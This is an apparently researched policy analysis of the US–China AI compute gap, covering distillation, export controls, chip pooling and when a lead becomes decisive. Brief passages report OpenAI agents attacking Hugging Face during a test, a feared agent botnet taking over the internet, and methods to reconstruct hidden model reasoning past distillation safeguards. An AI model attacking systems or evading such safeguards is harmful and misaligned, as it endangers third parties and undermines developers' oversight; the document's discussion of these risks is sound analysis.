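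Distillation probably saves less compute across a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of its method, so Epoch AI treats a sixfold saving as the upper limit for that case. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably shrink a compute gap severalfold but not tenfold.

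IFP estimates, using the R1 experiments among other evidence, that unauthorised distillation removes 6.5 months, or half, of the 13-month lead that compute alone should produce. At 13-fold annual growth, 6.5 months is equivalent to having four times as many chips, which matches the figure 80,000 Hours gives. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

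The match between IFP's remainder and the measured lag is weaker evidence than it appears. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives almost exactly the average gap on Epoch AI's index, which leaves no further reduction for copied methods or cheaper data to explain. If the real lead is nine months because American laboratories hold models back, all the channels together recover only four months. An estimate based on R1 also depends on the choice of benchmark, because the savings on MATH and GPQA differ so much.

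Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that people have oversold the effect of distillation. In Beren's view, outputs from a frontier model are a very efficient way to start a new model on reasoning, but they are far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and pointed to innovations in Chinese laboratories' published research.

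Lambert makes the most detailed case for doubting how much distillation helps in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The article responds to Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs. Lambert argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much for a new flagship model, but that Moonshot's 3.4 million and MiniMax's 13 million could together have supplied 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. However, training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, and finding out how to use them is a research problem in itself. Reinforcement learning also requires the student to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the compute, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

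CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a way around part of that last difficulty. A developer can have an American model grade its own model's attempts, which helps most on tasks where checking an answer takes skill, such as rewriting a large program in another language. The developer's model still has to generate the attempts, so Lambert's point about compute still holds. CNAS also argues that competitive companies would not run such large campaigns unless the benefits justified the cost. This is good evidence that distillation helps, but a campaign could easily be worth its cost even if it saved only a month or two.

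CNAS accepts that nobody can measure the effect of distillation cleanly. A proper experiment would train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders can't get. Benchmark results are also inconclusive. Chinese models are closer to American ones in coding than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because coding skills are easier to distill or because Chinese developers put more effort into them.

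The scale has grown since Lambert wrote. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, 151 million of them through Alibaba. That is over ten times the number in the February accusation, although message counts don't measure quality.

### The laboratories' countermeasures

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect accounts that harvest outputs for distillation. They have also moved to close a loophole, discovered in August, that exposed the hidden reasoning. Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses them. It says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell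 from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. In coding, the customer's computer has to carry out the model's edits and tests, so much of what a follower wants remains visible. A Chinese laboratory can copy those actions, run the code to check it, and continue with its own reinforcement learning.

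Tighter controls would affect some Chinese developers more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories depend on distillation because they lack data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. Alibaba's 151 million messages suggest that large companies find distillation useful too. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang thought ByteDance could keep closing the gap by copying Claude but would find it hard to get ahead that way.

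Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the lag, then three to six months, could grow to an estimated nine months as the distillation measures and the new limits on rented chips take effect. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, has argued that ending distillation and closing the loopholes in chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If growth is 13-fold a year and the follower gains nothing from copying, a ratio of 13 is enough for a 12-month lead. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of 169 or, at today's ratio of 16, a slowdown in frontier growth to fourfold a year.

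A backward-looking lag can grow by at most one month per month, even if the follower stops improving. The full effect of losing 6.5 months' worth of distillation would therefore take until at least spring 2027 to appear, and probably longer, because Chinese laboratories keep the data they have already collected and continue to improve their models.

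## When a compute gap becomes decisive

An eight-month lead could decide one contest and have no effect on another. People who call a compute gap decisive may mean any of four things, and each requires a different test.

| Meaning | The gap is decisive if | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | the follower can't assemble the chips for a particular training run in useful time | the chips the run needs and the most that one of the follower's projects can get |
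| Time | the lead outlasts a job the leader needs to finish | months of lead and months of work |
| Compounding | the leader's advantage speeds up its next advance | the two sides' rates of progress |
| Deployment | the leader can run enough extra AI workers to change an outcome | the compute each side can spend on that task |

### Exclusion

Rearranging the formula for a training run gives the number of chips it needs:

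$$N=\frac{F}{r\,u\,T}$$

The test needs a limit on *T*, because a country could complete a run of any size given enough time. Algorithmic progress sets one limit. A developer mostly has to keep the methods it chose at the start, so a rival who starts later with better ones can finish first. If algorithms improve by a factor of *a* each year and the number of chips is fixed, the best run for any finishing date lasts 1/ln *a* years. This is about 10 months at 3.2-fold a year, the rate used for the 13-month lag.

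The table uses that limit and 20 percent utilization, the central figure for China.

| Operations in the run | H100e needed | Share of the 4.3 million H100e China could use at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 93,000 | 2% |
| 10²⁸ | 930,000 | 22% |
| 10²⁹ | 9.3 million | 216% |

China can manage the smallest of these runs. It could do the run of 10²⁸ operations only if one project could get more than a fifth of the country's compute. OpenAI could have done that run in five and a half months with its whole fleet at the end of 2025. Even if China pooled all its compute, it could not do the run of 10²⁹ operations until its stock had more than doubled.

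CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also treats concentration as more important than national totals. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but still judged that China could match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. It projected that China might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips, but not once a single run needed millions, which it expected by 2030. The near-term judgment is probably too generous to China, because it counts chips regardless of speed. About 1.9 million of China's accelerators were H20s or similar models. At the H20's rated speed, they can do less arithmetic per second than 300,000 H100s.

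A country with fewer chips could narrow the gap by pooling them in one project. The AI Futures Project put the United States' share of the world's advanced chips at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, but expected China to put two-thirds of its share, or 10 percent of the world's chips, into one national project, starting in 2026. The largest American project would have 15 to 20 percent. That is only 1.5 to 2 times as many chips as China's project, a lead of two or three months at 13-fold annual growth, even though the United States as a whole would have five times as many as China. If China's share is now 7 percent, the same pooling would leave the largest American project with three to four times as many chips as China's, a lead of five to seven months. There is little sign of pooling on that scale, since China's national platform can assign work to only a small part of official capacity.

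A country that lacks the compute for a particular capability can usually reach it later. In the central estimate, the compute China can use grew about 1.5-fold in 2026. At that rate, and with algorithms improving 3.2-fold a year, a result that needs ten times the compute China can use today would come within reach in about a year and a half. The leader will have advanced further by then, so the gap matters if the leader can do something important in the meantime.

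### Time

A short lead is enough for some jobs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers, who had early access to the Claude Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A few months' head start is useful to a team that can work that quickly, but much less useful to an organisation that takes a year to install the fixes.

Safety research may need far longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks spending an extra year or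 two on making models safer before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The lag formula gives the cost of one way to slow down. If the leader gives up a share x of its compute and the follower changes nothing, the leader loses

$$\Delta L=12\times\frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)}{\ln g}$$

months of its lead, where g is the yearly growth of effective compute.

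| Share of compute given up | Months lost at 5-fold growth | Months lost at 13-fold growth | Months lost at 30-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 10.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 17.2 | 10.8 | 8.1 |

If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, it doubles about every three months, so losing half its compute would set the leader back about three months. An eight-month lead would shrink to about five months. The actual setback would be somewhat larger because laboratories also need compute to discover better algorithms.

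The table describes a single cut, after which growth resumes at the old rate. Slower growth sets a country back further, because the loss builds up each year. If the leader's effective compute grew 6.5-fold a year and the follower's grew 13-fold, the follower would close a 16-fold gap in four years.

Many safety rules would shorten an AI lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looks at proposals that would make companies publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can hack infrastructure or help build biological weapons. It describes the cost as tiny compared with that of a training run. If the tests took 1 percent of a laboratory's compute, they would shorten its lead by about a day and a half.

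Opponents of slowing down think that losing even a little of the American lead matters. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei accepts part of this argument. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, quotes him in ChinaTalk warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

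Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead is always better, so the need to get further ahead can always be used to argue against regulation. Qian thinks people keep raising the target because they worry about China's talent, data and electricity, although these factors would do little to change frontier progress during a slowdown.

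Qian is right that the number is missing, but the time test gives a way to find one. The lead has to exceed the planned slowdown, plus a margin for measurement error and for models that China has not released. The measured lead is about eight months, so the United States could not take an extra year or two and stay ahead unless Chinese progress slowed too.

American laboratories could well slow down and keep their lead, because Chinese laboratories learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk concludes that the two are more compatible than many people think. If American laboratories held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the real gap might not shrink. This argument is stronger for delayed releases than for limits on compute, because a laboratory that delays a release can keep improving its models in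 private, while one with less compute falls behind its own schedule.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a more selective slowdown, in which companies would move resources from the riskiest research into safety work and wider use of existing models if automated AI research passed a danger threshold set in advance. They also want to extend the American lead to gain time, but aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks.

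### Compounding

The lag formula assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms. Anthropic argues that the side with more compute will pull ahead in algorithms too, because it can run more experiments and because AI models increasingly do the research. A simple model shows what this claim requires. Let A be a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency and C its physical compute, and suppose that the growth rate of A is

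$$g_A=c\,C^{\lambda}A^{p}$$

Here c is a constant and λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research. The exponent p combines two effects. Better AI does more of the research, which raises p, but new discoveries get harder to find, which lowers it.

Suppose the leader has 16 times as much compute as the follower and λ is 0.25. The leader's research is then twice as fast at first, improving its algorithms 3.2-fold a year while the follower's improve 1.8-fold. Both start with equally good algorithms, neither adds chips, and neither copies the other.

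| p | Leader's improvement after three years | Follower's improvement | Algorithmic gap | Eventual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 times | 8.5 times | 46 times | no limit |
| 0 | 33 times | 5.7 times | 5.7 times | no limit |
| −0.5 | 7.5 times | 3.5 times | 2.1 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 4.5 times | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |

If p is zero or more, the leader's algorithmic advantage keeps growing. If p is negative, each advance makes the leader's next one harder, and the advantage settles at 16 to the power of λ/(−p). An initial advantage larger than that would shrink. These values of λ and p are invented, and small changes in p greatly affect the result.

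Copying limits the gap in a different way. If the follower can reproduce any new method within six months, its algorithms are never more than six months behind, whatever the value of p. But the same six-month lead gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. The difference in efficiency is 1.8-fold at today's assumed rate of progress and 3.2-fold at twice that rate.

The AI Futures Project expects compute to limit how much automation speeds up research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In its model, a thousandfold increase in research talent makes progress only 25 times faster. That still favours the side with more chips. It also weakens the case that China could make up for a chip shortage by employing two to four times as many researchers.

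The evidence that AI speeds up research is stronger than the evidence that this process feeds on itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, describes an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the change. It observed no strong diminishing returns. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for estimating p. Progress could also double in speed with a negative p if a laboratory's compute is growing quickly.

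Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports that in late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models, which included Argon.

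The two accounts are partly compatible. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that Kavukcuoglu also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and denied any sudden change. The October account deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave no details of how the self-improvement works.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures individual tasks. Between March and October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could complete alone rose from 23 to 46 percent. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent in writing code for systems that serve models. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. The agents are therefore valuable, but a laboratory without them could still stay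 ahead of one that had them if it had much more compute.

### Deployment

A 16-fold compute advantage shrinks to months when the question is who reaches a capability first. It doesn't shrink when the question is how many copies of a finished model each side can run. That number is

$$n=\frac{C\,i}{w}$$

where C is now a country's total compute, i is the share it devotes to a task, and w is the compute that each AI worker needs. With i and w equal on both sides, 16 times the compute runs 16 times as many workers.

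DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters, and therefore about 98 billion operations, for each token. An H100 running at 10 percent of its 8-bit rating could generate about 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 40 agents producing 50 tokens a second each. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei compared very powerful AI to a country of 10 million geniuses. Running 10 million agents at that rate would take about 250,000 H100e with a model of V4-Pro's size, or 2.5 million with one that used ten times as many parameters per token. Neither figure includes the computation needed to read prompts, which can be substantial for agents.

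A country with 16 times as much compute for this purpose could run 160 million such agents. Whether the extra 150 million would be decisive depends on the task. Agents searching for security flaws can divide the world's software among themselves, so a much larger group should find flaws much sooner. Drug developers would gain less once they had more promising molecules than laboratories could test.

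RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that total compute would remain an American advantage even if the two countries' models were equally good. It also forecast that China would match American models that year, which did not happen. The argument about total compute doesn't depend on that forecast. A lag in quality adds to the follower's disadvantage, because a weaker model may need more attempts at a task, or may fail no matter how many copies are running.

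The national ratio can still be a poor guide to a particular contest. Most American compute serves private customers. If the United States devoted 5 percent of its compute to cyber operations and China devoted half, a 16-fold national advantage would fall to 1.6-fold in that field. China's disadvantage is also smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, and generating text depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

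### Could a lead become permanent?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. He thought a project was more likely to gain such an advantage if AI advanced quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because the first project could then complete the transition before its rivals began it. A lead of a few months would be enough if the transition took weeks, but not if it took decades.

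Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration's chip controls stemmed partly from a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most tasks) would gain irreversible dominance. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about 2027 and 2028, when it expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself. It thinks strict enforcement of chip controls could turn a slight American lead that nearly disappears by 2030 into a strong one that lasts to 2035 and beyond. If progress in 2027 and 2028 determines which country dominates afterward, small differences in enforcement could decide the outcome.

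Anthropic sets out two scenarios for 2028. In the favourable one, tighter controls have secured a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which doesn't match the leading 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. The lead attracts allies and talent, which extend it further. This scenario would also be very good for Anthropic's business. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster and sells cheap AI services around the world. Both scenarios fall well short of Bostrom's definition, and Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won.

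Theft could immediately end a lead measured in time. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals finished American models. China would then have a stolen model's capability, but would still have to run it on its own chips. The United States would keep its advantage in deploying models and in developing the next one.

Rivals may also act before a gap becomes decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres, and that this threat could deter anyone from trying. A more convincing case for permanent dominance gives rivals a stronger reason to act early. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring this "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. Sabotage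 is harder against many data centres in several countries than against one, and a government has to know about a project before it can stop it.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Proponents of the dominance argument usually answer that sufficiently powerful AI would outweigh all of these. Bauschard then asks why anyone should expect the United States to control AI that powerful. The favourable scenarios depend on that control, because a country that reached such AI first and then lost control of it would have gained no advantage.

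The most ordinary objection is that users adopt new capabilities slowly. The leader's practical head start is its lead in models plus the follower's adoption time, minus the leader's own adoption time. If American users took 18 months to put a new capability to work and Chinese users took 10, an eight-month American lead in models would give the US no practical head start. Anthropic's second scenario depends on this effect. But Anthropic also expects governments to be able to field some military capabilities within weeks. If both sides could do that, adoption times would barely reduce the lead.

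## Whether a country needs compute parity to compete at the frontier

The leading Chinese laboratories have perhaps a sixteenth of the compute of the leading American ones, yet most measurements put their models less than a year behind. Some analysts conclude that a country can compete without parity if it has enough compute and uses it well. Others reply that benchmark scores are the wrong measure. They disagree partly about what it means to compete. Releasing one model close to the best takes much less compute than keeping several developers at that level for years, or running AI across a whole economy.

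### Total compute as the measure

Lennart Heim, writing for RAND in 2025, compared AI chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make many products at once or spread its costs over a large volume. On this view, similar benchmark scores between countries aren't surprising, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with less compute will instead have fewer companies at the frontier, fewer models in training at the same time and fewer AI workers to deploy.

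Chris McGuire also treats total computing power as the key quantity. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said government analysts had assumed China could link weak chips together without any loss. That assumption favours China but hardly affects the conclusion. McGuire calculated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia, if each company made only its best model. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million in 2026.

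The calculation is also an answer to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who asked on a podcast why China couldn't "just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together", given its cheap energy. Huang added that China makes 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips, but ChinaTalk points out that that figure would include the chips in cars and washing machines, which are useless for training AI.

People who think compute is decisive disagree about which aspect of it matters most. ChinaTalk argues that the quality and concentration of a country's best chips matter more than its total compute for building the most powerful model. The choice between these measures affects policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, first proposed capping China's total compute at 10 percent of America's. His later bill would instead limit the performance of each exported chip to 110 percent of that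 of the best chip China can make at scale.

The best reply to Heim is that anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on American chips. The Indian newspaper Mint described this in 2025 as a way around the hardware bans. But the company that runs the model collects most of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which leaves them less money for the next model.

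### Shortages at Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers have repeatedly run short of chips to serve their models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was so slow after its release in July 2025 that the company publicly acknowledged complaints about its speed. A year later, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its compute (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

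Executives say that serving users also leaves too little compute for research. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China and that meeting daily demand took up most of China's compute. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie thought the gap might be widening, because American companies keep many models private.

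The problem had spread to training by November. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that computing capacity inside China could not replace what the company rents abroad, and that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might be delayed until mid-2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* adds that Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

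These accounts are good evidence that chips limit what Chinese laboratories can do, but weaker evidence that the laboratories can't compete, since American developers run short too. In April 2026, OpenAI told investors that Anthropic was short of compute, according to Quartz (2026), but by November Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model.

### The case for sufficient compute

Anthropic's rise is some of the best evidence that a developer can lead without parity. At the end of 2025 it used about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI, and its cloud bill that year was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI. But Anthropic's compute has since grown quickly, and some forecasters expected the two companies to have similar capacity by the end of 2026. The example also involves a gap of 1.5 to 2.5 times, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a 16-fold gap.

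DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are more relevant tests because they have stayed within months of American models with far less compute. Zhipu says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times its size. Moonshot attributes the gains in its own model, Kimi K3, to changes in architecture. If these companies are right, good engineering can substitute for a lot of hardware.

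Epoch AI concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully make up the difference with better methods, though a breakthrough could change that. Many of the most important innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute. Copying a leader's methods or outputs helps a follower catch up, but it would need better methods of its own to overtake the leader.

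The November delays also suggest that part of the efficiency came from distilling other developers' models. One of The Business Times' sources said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5. Another said they had slowed Moonshot, which turned to Google's and Meta's models for training data instead. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance.

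Talent could be another substitute for chips. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent, data and every other input except computing power. Qian disagrees. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, which makes its models more impressive but leaves it with fewer people to try new ideas.

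A larger difficulty is that the compute needed to compete at the frontier keeps rising. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that compute for frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Before the new limits on rentals, the Institute for Progress (IFP) expected China's total compute to grow about 1.9-fold in 2027. If a frontier run took 5 percent of China's compute today and both rates lasted two years, a frontier run would then take 24 percent. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any fixed capability, but they don't stop the leader from using more.

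### Could China pool its chips?

McGuire concedes that China might be able to support one competitive company for a year or two if it concentrated its chips there. China seems to have enough compute for this. IFP puts China's total for 2026 at an estimated 4.6 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A project with 38 percent of China's 2026 total would therefore match what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

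However, the two figures are a year apart. If OpenAI's computing power quadruples again in 2026, as Epoch AI's analysis suggests, OpenAI alone will pass China's 4.6 million H100e in about September and reach about 7 million by December.

The table compares a pooled Chinese project with OpenAI at 7 million. The last column uses the lag formula and assumes that effective compute grows 13-fold a year and that both sides have equally good algorithms.

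| Share of China's compute in one project | H100e | OpenAI's advantage | Lag from compute alone (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 million | 15 times | 13 |
| One third | 1.5 million | 4.5 times | 7 |
| Two thirds | 3.1 million | 2.3 times | 4 |
| All | 4.6 million | 1.5 times | 2 |

The first row is close to the present ratio between leading laboratories. Pooling a third of the country's compute would therefore cut the lag predicted from compute alone by almost six months. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a project closer to the frontier has less to copy.

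A state project could gain about three months by not serving customers, who took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, because this would double the share of its compute available for research. But it would lose those three months if mixed and poorly connected hardware halved its useful output.

Mixed hardware is a serious problem. About 1 million of the 4.6 million H100e are in other countries, where an American licensing decision could cut off access to them. Huawei probably accounts for the largest stock of Chinese-made chips. Adding its expected 2026 output to ChinaTalk's April count gives about 1.6 million H100e, or 1.2 million without the 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poorly suited to reinforcement learning. The 1.2 million still span several generations of chips.

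The 1.2 million H100e are also scattered. Huawei's large site at Horinger holds about 81,000, so holding them all would take 15 sites of that size. A laboratory can run its experiments at many sites, which makes the scattering less of a handicap. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 93,000 H100e for ten months, slightly more than Horinger has. A run ten times larger would need 11 or 12 such sites working together to finish in the same time.

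New Nvidia chips would be easier to pool. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if four Chinese companies split three million H200s, each could build a data centre almost three times as large as the biggest in the world in late 2025. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong would give one project a large supply of identical, unused chips if Beijing let them in and their owners cooperated.

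Most other chips already have users. In ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate, training accounts for 23 percent of China's minimum hardware needs. A project that took a third of all compute would therefore use as much as every developer's training combined, plus part of the capacity for serving customers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would have to give chips to a rival or to the state. OpenAI, by comparison, used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Beijing could order companies to cooperate, but it has shown little sign of doing so.

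Pooling China's compute would become less useful the longer it was delayed. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach at least 10 gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts of Nvidia's GB200 racks would provide about 14 million H100e, twice what all of China would have if its rented capacity stopped growing. OpenAI may miss its target, but a Chinese project would have to start soon to get the year or two that McGuire thinks possible.

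### Adoption, cost and industry

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China is running several races at once. Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers care less about building artificial general intelligence than about using AI in manufacturing, health care and other industries. Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and machines that work in the physical world. Chan accepts that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and artificial general intelligence.

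There is evidence of progress in each area. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. An education entrepreneur quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* said the chip restrictions have barely affected companies that build AI into their products. Few of these companies train their own models, and those that do can manage without the best chips.

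Heim would reply that adoption depends on compute more than training does. A country can train a good model with a small part of its chips, but every additional user increases the compute needed to run it. Moonshot's closed subscriptions support this. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that China's AI buildout is only 15 to 20 percent the size of American investment, even though it forecasts that Chinese spending will double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026.

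Download counts are also a poor measure of economic effect. One company may download a model many times without using it, while another may serve millions of people from a single copy. Qian argues that claims about China's AI advantages often treat plans as achievements and generalize from a few examples. Chan's evidence shows that Chinese models are popular with developers and that China can build robots in quantity, but not that Chinese industry is getting more from AI than American industry.

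Still, the adoption argument is hard to dismiss for uses that need little compute. A factory that inspects parts with a small model gains nothing from a frontier model it can't afford. Total compute and frontier capability matter much more for research or cyber operations, where a better model or more copies can find what others miss.

### Do export controls speed self-sufficiency?

Huang argues for selling to China on the grounds that American export controls create the competitor they are supposed to hold back. In remarks reported by Tom's Hardware, he said that if American companies stay out, "Huawei has got China covered". He told AP that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 percent in 2025, and predicted that in 2026 Nvidia would fall to 8 percent and Huawei would rise to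 50 percent.

Market share is poor evidence for this because it can rise without an increase in production. If Huawei and the other Chinese companies had sold as much in 2026 as in 2025, Nvidia's decline to 8 percent would have raised Huawei's share from 40 to about 61 percent. Bernstein's forecast of 50 percent implies that other suppliers are growing faster than Huawei.

IFP objects more directly that Huawei's problem is supply, because controls on chipmaking tools prevent it from making enough accelerators and Beijing can guarantee buyers for whatever it does make. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* similarly argues that the tool controls have kept China a marginal producer, and that better tools would have helped CXMT make advanced HBM.

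Historical evidence also supports those who blame the controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a whole-of-nation effort to end China's dependence on Western chip technology. China had set ambitious semiconductor goals by 2014, but Chan says two rounds of American restrictions, under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, greatly intensified the effort. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term and perhaps speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

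Restricting chip exports to China raises demand for Huawei's chips, while restricting exports of chipmaking tools reduces how many Huawei can make. Huawei already sells all the chips it can produce, so extra demand can't raise its output much until memory supply and factory capacity grow. The demand can improve Huawei's software sooner, because Chinese developers who would have stayed with Nvidia now have a reason to adapt their programs to Huawei's Ascend chips and fix faults in the software. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

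Events in 2026 only partly support either side. Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China, but Beijing blocked most of the sales, so the permission did not restore Nvidia's market there. An analyst told AP that China would probably pursue self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia could sell there. Huang could answer that earlier controls made Beijing cautious, but if so, lifting the controls now would not undo that effect.

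A related argument is that American companies need Chinese revenue to pay for research. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) cited the $5.5 billion charge that Nvidia took after the H20 restrictions. That was under 3 percent of Nvidia's latest annual revenue of almost $216 billion, and in 2026 the company expected sales to keep growing without any data-centre revenue from China. The loss could matter more if demand elsewhere weakened. Brookings worries instead that extending chip controls to third countries would isolate American companies from other customers.

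The controls have probably reduced the compute China can use this decade and sped up its move to domestic software. Their effect on its factories is less certain, because tool restrictions slow the expansion that the government is paying to accelerate.

### Overtaking after 2030

At the January conference, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed with the pessimists. He thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, and pointed to electric vehicles, where China scaled up quickly and took the lead. But he said China would need better chipmaking and more willingness to take research risks.

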